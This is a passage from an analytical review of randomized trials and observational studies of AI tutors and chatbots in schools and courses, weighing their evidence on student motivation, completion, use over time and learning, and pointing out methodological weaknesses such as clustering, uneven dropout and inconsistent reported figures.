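An official chatbot may have made AI seem acceptable in the course, leading students to use ChatGPT or another tool they already had. Palmer notes that students in the trial had access to such tools. This could have affected students who never opened the assistant, and the blog post by L O L G O P reports lower grades among them too. But students who have a chatbot do their work normally still submit it, and often get higher marks. Bastani and colleagues saw practice scores rise sharply in Turkey, and Strömberg and colleagues saw the same with real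 homework. At Maryland, submissions and other recorded participation fell and homework scores did not rise, so heavier use of outside chatbots is at best a partial explanation.

A loss of interest could also affect students who don't use the tutor, as it may have in the programming course. Maryland's students had much more to lose by acting on it, because an undergraduate who stops handing in work fails, while someone taking a free course can just leave when they lose interest.

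### Did instructors change their courses, or differ from the start?

Recorded participation depends partly on how many activities a course offers. If one biology instructor sets a quiz every week and another sets one a month, the second instructor's students will record far fewer quizzes even if they are just as keen. An instructor whose class had the assistant might have dropped some online quizzes because students could now practise with a chatbot, or moved discussions into the classroom because she worried about AI-written posts. Either change would lower the figures for everyone in her class, whether or not they used the assistant, which is the pattern that needs explaining.

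Changes in teaching can also affect how students feel about a class. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a randomized trial in which students found classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important when their teachers used AI. The Maryland assistant was for students rather than teachers, so this trial only gives a reason to check what the Maryland instructors did.

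The instructors may also have differed before the trial began. Random assignment balances such differences less reliably across 30 instructors than across the thousands of units in the programming course. Maryland's 2,379 students averaged 79 per instructor, and students in the same class share a lecturer, a marking policy and assignments. If a fifth of the variation in grades lies between instructors, the standard correction divides the number of students by 1 + 78 × 0.2, or 16.6, which gives the trial about the precision of one that randomized 143 students individually. Such a trial could easily show a gap of up to a third of a standard deviation in either direction even if the chatbot had no effect.

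This calculation is rough, and comparing instructors of the same course should make the estimates somewhat more precise. It suggests that the estimated falls in grades, 0.37 and 0.29 SD, are near the limit of what chance could produce. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall in participation. If half the variation in participation lies between instructors, the margin of error is about half an SD, well below the estimated fall of 0.90 SD. The margin would be wider if instructors account for more than half the variation, and it is wider for the same-course comparison, which used only some of the 30 instructors.

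The number of instructors raises another doubt. EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, a conference listing, lists over 40 instructors and 3,000 students for the Maryland study. These larger numbers may include people who signed up but were never assigned to a group. But if some instructors left after learning which group they were in, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

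Differences between instructors, whether they existed before the trial or arose during it, seem the most likely explanation for much of Maryland's result. Researchers could test this with the university's records. They could count the quizzes, discussions and assignments each instructor set, then measure participation as a share of what students could have done. They could also look at the same instructors' classes from a year earlier. If participation was already much higher under the instructors whose sections later went without the assistant, the assistant did not cause the gap.

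Until someone does this, the programming course provides the better evidence. Its effect was much smaller, but the researchers randomized thousands of individuals who all took the same course with the same homework. Li and colleagues' trial at 19 universities also makes an average fall in engagement as large as Maryland's unlikely. However, the instructors in that trial had designed their own aids and may have given students more reason to use them.

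### What fewer clicks mean

Page views and days active on the site are poor evidence of motivation. A student who loves history may download every reading in the first week and rarely return, while another who is lost may open the same page ten times in an evening. Fewer submissions are more worrying, since they usually mean that a student did less of the assigned work. But she may have been working for the marks all along. She would then have submitted less because the marks mattered less to her or because she ran out of time, whether or not she liked the subject.

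The optional exam is better evidence. Students received feedback and a line on their certificate recording the attempt, but no grade, and the researchers had designed the exam to take 50 minutes. Students who took it on those terms probably wanted to know how well they could program. The fall of 4.3 points is therefore a sign that the offer made some students less willing to go on, at least for a few weeks in 2023. However, some students who skipped the exam may still have been programming on their own.

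Neither trial's activity records can show whether there was a lasting change in students' interest in the subject. Maryland could look for a clue in enrolment records by counting how many students in each group chose another course in the same subject the following year, when the assistant was no longer part of the class.

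## Whether the tutor's design decides the outcome

Maryland's assistant drew its answers from each instructor's course materials, but most students ignored it. Supporters of tutors can reply that its design was poor in other ways, and Sungu and other critics of ready answers also think design matters. If design does matter, an average effect across all chatbots is of little use to a school, which needs to know what features to look for.

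Comparing separate trials cannot show which design features affect the outcome, because the Harvard and Maryland trials, for example, differed in their students, subjects and reasons for use as well as in the tutor's design. Better evidence comes from trials that randomly assign similar students to different versions of a tutor, ideally versions that differ in only one way. The versions in the Turkish trial differed in at least two ways, because the tutor that gave hints also had the correct solutions in its instructions.

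### A generic and a tailored chatbot in Belgium

Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte ran the largest trial of this kind, using a module on Belgian taxes. In early 2025 they randomly assigned 2,440 secondary students, within 120 classrooms, to ordinary course materials, a generic chatbot or a tailored one. The tailored chatbot raised completion of the module by 9.7 percentage points and the generic one lowered it by 5.0. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte conclude that a badly designed tool can drive students away.

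"Completion" here means finishing the test and questionnaire after the lesson, which only 617 students, about a quarter, did. A student who worked through every page on taxes but stopped before the test counts as disengaged.

The completion rates in the paper's text also differ from those in its regression table. The text gives 19.3 per cent for the control group and 23.8 per cent for the generic chatbot, which would make the generic chatbot better than ordinary materials. The table gives 23.8 per cent for the control group, which implies 19.3 per cent for the generic chatbot and 33.5 per cent for the tailored one. The table is almost certainly right, because its rates produce 617 finishers, whereas the rates in the text would produce about 620. A third set of figures in the paper also shows the control group finishing more often than the generic group, although those figures add up to 736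 finishers.

The size of the generic chatbot's effect is less certain than the paper suggests. In the main analysis, which adjusts for school and student background, the fall of 5.0 points has a standard error of 0.6. Without those adjustments, the standard error is 2.1. The adjusted model explains less than 5 per cent of the variation in completion, so the adjustments should not have made the estimate nearly four times as precise. In the simpler analysis, the fall is 4.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 8.6, so it could be close to zero. The tailored chatbot's rise is solid in the same analysis, at 9.7 points with an interval from 5.4 to 13.9.

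The fall was about 9 points among students in technical and vocational tracks and close to zero among the rest. This difference could matter a good deal to schools, but the researchers checked about ten characteristics, and one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

The cause of each effect is also unclear. According to the trial's registration, students with the generic chatbot got a "reduced learning path" and had to find the answers by asking a general-purpose AI. They therefore differed from the control group in having less instruction as well as a chatbot, and may have given up because nobody had explained taxes to them. The tailored chatbot led students through the lesson, which could have kept them going, but so could its local content or adaptive feedback. Maryland's experience suggests that local content is not enough by itself.

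### What uneven dropout does to the estimates

When one version of a tutor keeps more students than another, comparing only the students who finish can be badly misleading. Suppose two groups of 100 students each have 25 students at every level of interest in taxes from 1 to 4, the most interested students are the most likely to finish, and a chatbot changes nobody's interest. If 25 students finish in the control group, all of them are at level 4, so their average is 4. If the chatbot's format leads 50 students to finish, half are at level 4 and half at level 3, so their average is 3.5. The chatbot appears to have lowered interest by half a point because it kept students who would otherwise have left.

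Something like this probably happened in Belgium. Students who finished had scored higher on the test before the lessons than those who didn't, and the gap was widest with the generic chatbot, which lost the most students. Among students who finished, the paper's estimated effect on immediate learning is three times as large for the generic chatbot as for the tailored one (0.18 SD against 0.06), but that is a weak basis for recommending the generic chatbot.

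Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte try to solve this problem by estimating the effect on "compliers", the students who finished only because they got the tailored chatbot. The method scales up the effect of an offer, as in the programming course, so it needs results for everyone in each group, whether or not they finished. The researchers ran it on 616 students for immediate learning and 141 for retention two months later, all of whom had finished. The estimates therefore still compare finishers with finishers. The paper's most striking result, a gain of 0.36 SD in retention, comes from the 141, who are under 6 per cent of the students in the trial.

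The estimate for all 2,440 students is much smaller. In the results table, offering the tailored chatbot raised immediate learning by 0.036 SD. The abstract gives 0.06, which seems to be the figure for finishers. To get 0.036, the researchers assumed that everyone who skipped the test had learned nothing. This assumption favours whichever group has more finishers, although the researchers call it conservative. If finishers in every group gained an average of 0.37 SD, the chatbot would have taught them no better than a worksheet, but its finishing rate, which was 9.7 percentage points higher, would still produce the whole effect. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing students had made the median gain, the effect fell to 0.008 SD.

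The paper best addresses the gap in completion rates by discarding enough of the highest- or lowest-scoring finishers from the tailored group to match the control group's rate. This bounds the effect on immediate learning between 0.01 and 0.11 SD, assuming the tailored chatbot discouraged nobody who would otherwise have finished. Both bounds are positive, but with fewer than 200 finishers left in each group, chance could move either by roughly 0.2 SD.

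The assumption about missing students determines the result for motivation. The table gives the estimated effect, compared with ordinary materials, on the trial's scale of attitude and motivation.

| Assumed change in motivation among non-finishers | Generic chatbot | Tailored chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| The lowest among finishers | −0.16 | +0.24 |
| The median among finishers | −0.02 | −0.01 |
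| The highest among finishers | +0.14 | −0.31 |

The tailored chatbot looks motivating if the missing students lost interest and demotivating if they gained it. The questionnaires before and after the lessons also covered different topics. Beforehand, students rated statements about enjoying new subjects in general and working with computers. Afterwards, they rated statements about taxes, such as whether they found it interesting to learn how tax rules work. A student who likes school but finds tax dull would appear to have lost motivation.

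The researchers have since revised their results. *The Tailoring Premium* (De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez, 2025), a registry entry updated in November, reports a 13.2-point rise in completion and a learning effect of 0.126 SD for the same 2,440 students. The learning estimate has more than tripled without any new data, so it must depend heavily on how the researchers handle missing results. The new abstract does not mention a fall in completion with the generic chatbot. The registration lists motivation as a primary outcome but not completion, which suggests that the researchers began using completion to measure engagement after seeing how many students had left.

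The main result for the tailored chatbot still holds. Students did not choose their version, and considerably more of them finished the lesson with the tailored one. This is good evidence that design affects whether students finish a lesson, but we cannot tell from the trial whether they became more interested in taxes.

### Reading before asking

Teachers who worry that chatbots give ready answers often want students to try the material alone first. Fischer and colleagues also expected this to work better. In a laboratory in Berlin, their students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook, either alone, with a GPT-4 tutor throughout, or with the tutor only after the first ten minutes.

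| Access to the tutor | Minutes before first question | Test score compared with text only | Enjoyment of preparing compared with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.7 | +0.34 SD | +0.20 SD (not significant) |
| After ten minutes | 11.2 | +0.13 SD (not significant) | +0.31 SD |

The data do not support the prediction that waiting for the tutor would help students. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait (p = 0.066). This result is too uncertain to show that waiting does harm, but it makes a large benefit from waiting unlikely. The delay itself may not explain the gap, because students who waited also had less time with the tutor (15 minutes instead of 25).

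Students who had to wait for the chat sent a burst of questions as soon as it opened, then asked fewer. Those who had the tutor throughout started slowly and asked more as they went on. Fischer and colleagues think the first group had built up confusions that the second group could clear up immediately. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Students with unrestricted access read for nearly six minutes before asking anything, which is the evidence that the tutor did not reduce reading effort. But the researchers did not measure how much students read after their first question, and the control group could only read. Students with unrestricted access may therefore have read much less in total and still learned more. They also used a somewhat larger share of their messages to request summaries and other memory aids than students who had to wait, and a smaller share to ask about concepts,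 but neither difference was statistically significant.

The trial shows that students with a chatbot do not always abandon the text immediately, and that unrestricted access can improve test scores. It provides weaker evidence about effort, because students could not leave early, open another website or check a phone, and they earned 25 cents for every correct answer. The tutor also seemed to help mainly those who could already manage their own studying. It raised scores by 0.50 SD among students who did not much mind being bored, while those who did mind gained almost nothing. The researchers treat this as suggestive because the subgroups were small.

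Enjoyment was the closest measure to motivation. Students who had to wait enjoyed preparing more than the control group did, but students with unrestricted access did not enjoy it significantly more. The difference between the two tutor groups could easily be chance (p = 0.39), so these results don't establish that waiting makes study more enjoyable.

### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also adapt the work it sets rather than the way it talks. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python course for students at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lectures and the same GPT-4o tutor, which had instructions not to give direct answers. Half worked through each module's problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of each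 new problem.

Students could resubmit a program as often as they liked but had to get it right before moving on. Almost every problem therefore ended in a correct answer, so final answers were a poor measure of how much a student had understood. Instead, a language model counted each student's submissions that changed the program's logic, ignoring those that only corrected typing errors. The software used this count to update its estimates of how many such submissions the student needed at first, how fast that number was falling, and how low it would eventually go. It then simulated several possible sequences of problems and set the next problem's difficulty, on a four-level scale, to match the most promising sequence.

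On a final exam taken on paper without AI, students given adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher than the control group. The gain was 0.22 SD among beginners and almost zero among those who already knew some Python. Dropout does not seem to explain the gain, because the analysis left out similar shares of the control group (26.7 per cent) and the adaptive group (26.2 per cent), without the imbalance that makes the Belgian estimates unreliable. But more than half of the excluded students were in their final year, and the software started a month late for them. Including them lowers the effect to about 0.11 SD, which is no longer significant.

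Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to engagement, by which they mean time and attempts. Both groups completed about the same number of problems. According to The Hechinger Report, students with adaptive problems spent about three minutes longer on each problem, or roughly an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the other group. In the paper's statistical analysis, this extra time accounts for essentially all of the exam gain.

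The extra time may be a sign of difficulty rather than interest. The software set harder problems on average, and harder problems take longer. Students also needed to finish them to earn a certificate that they could use in college applications, so many would have kept going even if they weren't enjoying it. The researchers tried to rule out difficulty as the cause of the exam gain with data from an earlier pilot, in which difficulty varied at random. In that analysis of 28 students, problems one level harder raised exam scores by an estimated 0.42 SD, with a standard error of 0.36. This is compatible with no effect and with an effect far larger than the one in Taipei.

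Students' conversations with the tutor are more persuasive evidence of engagement. A language model rated each conversation, giving high marks for seeking explanations and low marks for seeking answers, and the adaptive group scored higher. Both groups had the same chatbot with the same guardrails, so students' tendency to ask for answers depended partly on the problems they were given. A student who finds a problem difficult but manageable has more reason to ask how it works than one who is bored or lost.

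The trial cannot show whether students grew more interested in programming, because the researchers asked about motivation only near the start. At that point, 43.5 per cent of the adaptive group and 32.0 per cent of the control group said they had joined mainly to learn skills for the AI era. Chance could explain this difference, given the number of characteristics compared, and adjusting for it barely changed the exam result. All the students had volunteered, and The Hechinger Report describes many of them as highly motivated, so the effect on reluctant students could be quite different.

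The researchers also randomly assigned the chatbot one of three teaching styles. One version encouraged students to reason their way to a discovery, one emphasized repetition and immediate feedback, and one acted as a "learning buddy". They found no meaningful difference in exam scores or engagement between the styles. This is a reason to doubt that rewording the prompt will greatly improve a tutor, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of adaptive problems.

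### Helping students correct their mistakes

The Taipei chatbot responded only when students asked. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested a tutor that stepped in after every mistake. The researchers recruited 400 American adults online who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and gave them three similar practice problems. They randomly varied the feedback after each attempt. Some participants saw only the correct equation, some also got a standard explanation, and some got an extra explanation of their own error written by a language model. The rest entered a chat in which the model asked a series of smaller questions until they found the answer, and gave it to them if they had not found it after six replies.

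| Feedback | Interest in the session | Interest in the topic | Frustration | Score on similar problems | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4.20 | 2.92 | 3.13 | 41% | 6.8 |
| Standard explanation | 4.14 | 2.82 | 3.23 | 48% | 6.8 |
| Personalized explanation | 4.20 | 2.84 | 3.05 | 42% | 7.3 |
| Questions in a chat | 4.65 | 3.12 | 2.53 | 54% | 13.3 |

People who got questions found the session 0.38 SD more interesting than the two explanation groups did, although theirs took nearly twice as long. They also scored 0.24 SD higher on similar problems (p = 0.048), but no better on two problems that went beyond what they had practised. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the questions would not improve learning and would make the session feel more burdensome, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain the result.

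One item, a closer measure of cultivated interest, asked how much people would like to learn more about constraint equations. The chat group's advantage was 0.24 SD, which just missed significance (p = 0.055). Its advantage over people who saw only the correct answer was smaller, roughly 0.17 SD judging by the averages in the table. The researchers measured all of this within minutes of the session, so the results show at most a promising first reaction.

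The personalized explanations had no detectable effect on interest or learning. This result counts against the common argument that chatbots motivate students by responding to each student's specific error. The standard explanation may already have given people what they needed, or being told what went wrong may matter less than correcting it.

Asher and colleagues favour the second account. In the chat group, each error that a person eventually corrected was associated with 0.45 SD more interest in the session and 0.39 SD more in the topic, compared with errors left uncorrected. However, people who find algebra easier are more likely both to correct an error and to enjoy the session. The chat also combined another try, smaller questions, tailored feedback, an encouraging tone and more time. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed set of questions written by a teacher might have done as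 well.

Dropout could be a problem here too, because the researchers kept recruiting until 400 people had finished. If people who disliked the long chat left, the chat would seem more interesting than it was. The four groups ended up with 99 to 101 people each, which suggests that dropout was similar across groups, unless the survey software replaced people as they left.

### Single features and combinations

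Taken together, these trials support the view that design matters, but they have isolated few of the features that matter.

| What the researchers varied | What else changed with it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching style of the chatbot (Taipei) | Little | No detectable difference |
| Personalized explanation of errors (online adults) | Little | No detectable difference |
| Ten minutes of reading first (Berlin) | Less time with the tutor | No sign of a benefit |
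| Adaptive choice of problems (Taipei) | Harder problems on average | More time per problem, higher exam scores |
| Guided correction of errors (online adults) | Extra tries, tone and time | More interest in the session |
| Tailoring to the curriculum (Belgium) | Adaptive feedback and the form of the lesson | More students finished |

The clearest benefits are in the lower half of the table, where several things changed at once. Perhaps the features work only in combination, since smaller questions are of little use to a student who gets no second try. Or the benefit may come from something mostly unrelated to the chatbot, such as more time or a better-organized lesson. A school that buys the whole combination may not care which explanation is right, but a developer who copies one feature could easily choose one that doesn't help on its own.

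There is less evidence that a bad design does harm than the wide agreement on the point suggests. The main evidence is that exam scores were lower with unrestricted GPT-4 in Turkey, and that completion showed a small, uncertain fall with the generic chatbot in Belgium, where students also had less instruction. In Berlin, students who could use a tutor whenever they liked did better than students with no tutor. However, being free to use a tutor at any time is different from being able to get unrestricted answers from it, and students preparing for a test in a supervised room had little to gain from copying.

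## Whether students use the tutors, and whether interest lasts

Students in the Berlin and Taipei trials had good reasons to use their tutors. One group earned money for correct answers, and the other was working towards a certificate. Students elsewhere often have no such reason. In the online programming course, only 14.2 per cent of those with access to the GPT-4 chat opened it before the exam. Even a well-designed tutor can do little for students' interest in a subject if they seldom open it. Records of use also cover weeks or months, whereas most questionnaires cover a single afternoon.

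### The five-percent problem

Low use was a problem for educational software long before chatbots. Developers often report gains only for students who used a program as recommended. For Khan Academy, a free website of lessons and exercises, that means at least 30 minutes a week. *The 5 Percent Problem* (Holt, 2024), published in Education Next, reports that 4.7 per cent of students in a Khan Academy study used it that much, and that the share was similarly low for other mathematics programs. *The solution for the ‘other 95 percent’ to learn math* (Horn, 2024) lists the gains reported for four of these programs, from 0.14 SD for IXL to 0.26 SD for Khan Academy.

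A school that buys a program because of such a figure will probably be disappointed. If 4.7 per cent of students gain 0.26 SD and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is about 0.01 SD. Even the 0.26 SD may be too high, because students who practise every week differ from those who don't. Education Next's *The Practice Problem* reports that students who used Zearn, another mathematics platform, as intended were more likely to come from high-income neighbourhoods and less likely to be at risk.

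Goblins, a mathematics practice website, has an AI tutor that helps students by text, by speech and on a shared whiteboard. About 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to the site in the 2025–26 school year. Only 6 per cent of them used it for at least half an hour a week, so Goblins did hardly better than Khan Academy by the standard Holt applied to the latter. Barshay reports that half of the students solved at least two problems a week, but according to Goblins, two problems take only about five minutes.

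Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end mathematics test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. (The company's website gives a figure of about 0.24 SD.) This was not a randomized trial, and the students' existing motivation could explain the link. If one of two students with the same score last year has started to enjoy mathematics, she does her Goblins problems, but she also finishes her other homework and asks when she is lost. She will probably score higher than the other student this year with or without Goblins. Matching students on last year's scores does not remove this difference in motivation.

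The time students spent practicing makes this explanation more likely. A student who just reached the threshold solved about 50 problems in the year, which would take roughly two hours. In a two-year trial in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, estimated that an hour of practice on Khan Academy raised mathematics scores by about 0.007 SD. At that rate, a gain of 0.11 SD would take about 15 hours. Many Goblins users did more than the minimum, and an hour on Goblins may raise scores more than an hour on Khan Academy. But it would have to raise them far more to account for the whole difference.

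Teachers' choices also complicate the comparison. Some assigned Goblins to whole classes, some gave it only to struggling students, and others skipped it. Teachers who set problems every week may be well organized in other ways that raise scores. But if teachers gave the most problems to students who were falling behind, the comparison could understate a real benefit. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomized trial.

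### A reading platform with and without human support

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which 355 primary school pupils had time set aside for an AI reading platform. The Stanford University researchers do not name the platform or say whether it runs on a language model. In District A, 174 pupils in grades 1 to 5 used it in after-school programmes. In District B, 181 pupils in grades 1 to 3 used it during the school day.

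Every pupil was meant to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks, depending on the site. Some worked alone, and others worked in small groups with a human tutor, who was a staff member in District A and a middle-school student in District B. These tutors encouraged the children and sorted out technical problems but did not teach reading. They spent about half of each session on a check-in and a closing reflection, which left 15 minutes for the platform.

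| Measure | District A, alone | District A, with human tutor | District B, alone | District B, with human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the platform per week | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Stories read per week | 0.28 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 2.05 |
| Ever used the platform | 61% | 68% | 53% | 52% |

The figures for pupils with a human tutor are the average for pupils working alone plus the estimated effect. The increases in stories read are statistically significant in both districts. The increase in minutes is significant in District B, but the extra minute in District A is not significant at the usual threshold. The paper's abstract describes the 2.2 and 5.2 minutes as averages among pupils who used the platform, but those averages include pupils who never used it. Among users alone, the averages work out at about 3.6 and 9.8 minutes.

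Over the whole study, human support added about 22 minutes of use per pupil in District A and 98 in District B. Pupils with a human tutor scored 0.05 SD lower on spring reading tests in District A and 0.13 SD lower in District B, but neither difference is statistically significant. An hour and a half of extra practice, spread over months, is unlikely to produce a visible change in reading.

These small totals understate how much the human tutors increased use of the platform, because pupils with tutors had half as much time for it as pupils working alone. In District B, pupils with tutors used about a third of their available time, while those working alone used less than a tenth of theirs. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023), an earlier, non-randomized study in three American middle schools, also found that students used mathematics software more when they had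 human tutors.

The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* lists boredom with the platform among several possible reasons for the low use, along with a preference for asking the teacher. But even among the District B pupils with a human tutor, almost half never used the platform. Many of these pupils probably had few sessions or none, since a child who sat with a tutor twice a week for months, getting help with the platform, would probably have logged in at least once. Their low use may therefore not mean that they found the platform dull.

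District B pupils working alone used the platform in only about four weeks of the study. In the weeks they used it, they averaged 25.8 minutes, close to the 30 that the provider recommends. Pupils at one District B school used it in 14 weeks out of 30, and those at the other in fewer than 4 out of 21. Seven-year-olds do not usually decide whether a session takes place, so their weekly minutes reflect how well adults kept to the timetable, perhaps more than what the children wanted.

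### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low had fewer problems with the timetable. They worked in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, with students who were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions. In each school, they randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, its language-model tutor, which gives hints and questions instead of answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in most schools included other mathematics software. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial cannot isolate Khanmigo's effect.

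With the sessions, students in the chosen grades averaged about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, an amount that only 4.7 per cent of students had reached in Holt's example. They used the tutor, Khanmigo, much less. Oreopoulos and Low examined the messages of 563 students in the second year and found that 96 per cent had used it at least once. But the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercises in which they made a mistake. About one student in ten messaged it in at least half of those exercises.

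The researchers also sorted the messages by type:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as "Help me check my answer" | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low point out that short answers could be a sign of minimal effort or of students doing what the tutor asked. A student who types "48" when Khanmigo asks for an area has answered the question. The content of the messages is more informative than their length. Only about one in seven contained a question or a reason of the student's own, so, as at Maryland, the tutor seldom had much of the students' own thinking to respond to.

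On mathematics tests, students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the others. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, says he wants to "anchor on" 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of participation in the second year, when students practised most. Both figures are about what earlier research on Khan Academy practice without AI would predict, and Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gain mainly to practice.

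In their paper, Oreopoulos and Low attribute how little students talked to Khanmigo more to a lack of interest in learning than to any defect in the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". They report no survey of motivation, though, so this is an inference from the messages. A simpler explanation is that students could ask the teacher or specialist who led each session, usually with four to eight students. The researchers did not count those questions, and some students who ignored Khanmigo after a mistake may have asked the adult for help instead.

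Other students evidently disliked being asked questions. In one exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, Khanmigo asks about the rows and columns of a rectangle, and the student replies that there is "no point doing it again" after getting it wrong. Bastani and colleagues' trial in Turkey suggests that more students would have used a chatbot that gave answers, but that would have been weak evidence of interest in mathematics.

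Having to click to open the chat, as students did for most of the trial, does not seem to have been the main obstacle to using Khanmigo. On 29 January 2026 Khan Academy made it open automatically soon after the page loaded, but the share of exercises in which students sent a message did not detectably change.

Khan Academy has since made Khanmigo offer help automatically after a wrong answer and respond only briefly to students who ask for help before trying, according to *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026). It also plans to count problems that students redo with the tutor towards the correct answers they need. This credit will probably increase use, but it will also make use a weaker sign of interest, because students will have what Ryan and Deci call an external reason to start a chat.

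### Teacher-led and voluntary use

Students used these tools most when a teacher assigned them. In Arizona, teachers chose the Goblins problems and could upload their own. Jing Liu, who led that study and the Maryland trial, gives some of the credit to a talking cartoon version of the students' own teacher. "It was like talking to your own teacher," he told Barshay. If he is right, the tutor appealed to students partly because they already had a relationship with that teacher. But nobody compared the avatar with an anonymous voice, and the real teacher's weekly assignments could have had the same effect.

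The clearest example of teacher-led use is a 2026 trial of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports that 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms took part. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms, according to the trial's protocol, Fab AI's *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on mathematics achievement*. They asked teachers to use Guided Learning, a Gemini mode meant for studying, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. That comes to an hour and a half a week, about three times the average practice in Tennessee.

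Offering classes these lessons raised mathematics scores by 0.26 SD. Google makes Gemini and helped to write the report, but the trial was large, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. The main result measures learning, not engagement. Even a perfect record of use would be weak evidence of motivation here, because students used Gemini when their teacher told them to. The comparison with voluntary tutors is also rough, because schools in Port Loko District, where the trial took place, differ from American schools in much more than whether students choose to use the chatbot. Students there may also have had less help to begin with.

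An experiment without a chatbot separates the effect of supervision from that of access more cleanly. All 83 government boarding schools in a trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, had Khan Academy. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports very large gains when schools also got a stronger structure for using it. Schools often have to overcome technical trouble, crowded timetables and their own doubts before students can practice regularly, and the schools in the Stanford trials probably faced some of these obstacles too.

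Required use could help or harm motivation. On Hidi and Renninger's account, students need to meet a subject repeatedly before interest in it can take hold, and many will not do so voluntarily. A teacher can also notice when a student is bored and change the task. But students may resent compulsory sessions, which take away some of the autonomy that supporters of tutors count as a benefit. In Tennessee, students practised because it was timetabled, but starting a conversation with Khanmigo was optional, and most of the time they didn't start one.

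### Whether early interest fades

A novelty effect, in which early interest fades, is a separate problem from low use at the start. The best-known evidence that interest in a chatbot fades predates language-model tutors. *Stimulating and sustaining interest in a language course* (Fryer et al., 2017) followed 122 foreign-language students for twelve weeks. Each student did speaking tasks with a chatbot and with a human partner at different times, and rated how interesting the tasks were. Interest in the chatbot tasks fell after the first one, but interest in the human-partner tasks did not. Only interest in the human-partner tasks predicted students' later interest in the course.

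That chatbot was far less capable than GPT-4, and a partner that cannot follow a conversation soon becomes tiresome. Better models may have removed this cause of boredom. But if interest held up with the human partners because they were human, students could lose interest in a fluent chatbot too.

At least two studies from 2025 and 2026 repeatedly measured students' interest in a language-model tutor, or their use of one, over roughly a term. There may well be more, because the field is growing fast. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers on the causal effects of AI in education, up from 20 in its review eight months earlier.

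In one of the two, the Verona homework trial, weekly ratings did not fall significantly over eight weeks, although the tutor group was too small to rule out a fall. The result may differ from Fryer and colleagues' because the Verona chatbot gave feedback on homework, which stays useful after it stops being new.

The other is the Tennessee trial, which tracked use over two school years but not interest. The table gives weekly averages for students in the grades with Khanmigo. Dividing chats by practice time gives a rough measure of how often students used the tutor while practicing.

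| Period | Practice per week (minutes) | Khanmigo chats per week | Chats per hour of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| February–April 2025 | 22.3 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| August–September 2025 | 33.1 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| October–December 2025 | 33.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| February–April 2026 | 29.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Students chatted with Khanmigo about as often per hour of practice at the end of the trial as at the beginning. These figures do not show a collapse in use, although Barshay writes that students "largely stopped using" Khanmigo when it refused to give answers. The rate rose in August and September 2025 and then fell back, as it would with a novelty effect, and about two-fifths of the students with Khanmigo in that period were new to the study. But that period was also the shortest, at four weeks, and the start of a school year differs from the rest in other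 ways.

The averages also include students who had left the remedial programme because their scores had improved. Among students still in the programme, chats held steady at about 2.6 a week during the second year while practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes, so chats per hour fell by only about an eighth. Any novelty effect at that stage was small. A larger effect could have appeared and faded in the autumn of 2024, before the first period in the table, when some students were already using the platform.

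As students get used to a chatbot, they can also change what they use it for without changing how often they use it. In Turkey, requests for the answer made up a growing share of what students asked unrestricted GPT-4, a change that a count of chats would not have shown.

The Tennessee trial also included some students who lost access. The researchers had assigned grades rather than individuals, so a student could spend one year with Khan Academy and Khanmigo and then move up into a grade without them. About a quarter of the comparison students in the second year had been in a grade with access the year before. Over the whole trial, comparison students averaged about nine seconds a week on Khan Academy, so evidently few former users went back to it on the accounts the researchers could see. But their schools no longer gave them time for it, and the records would not include any extra mathematics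 they did elsewhere.

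## What motivation measures can show about lasting interest

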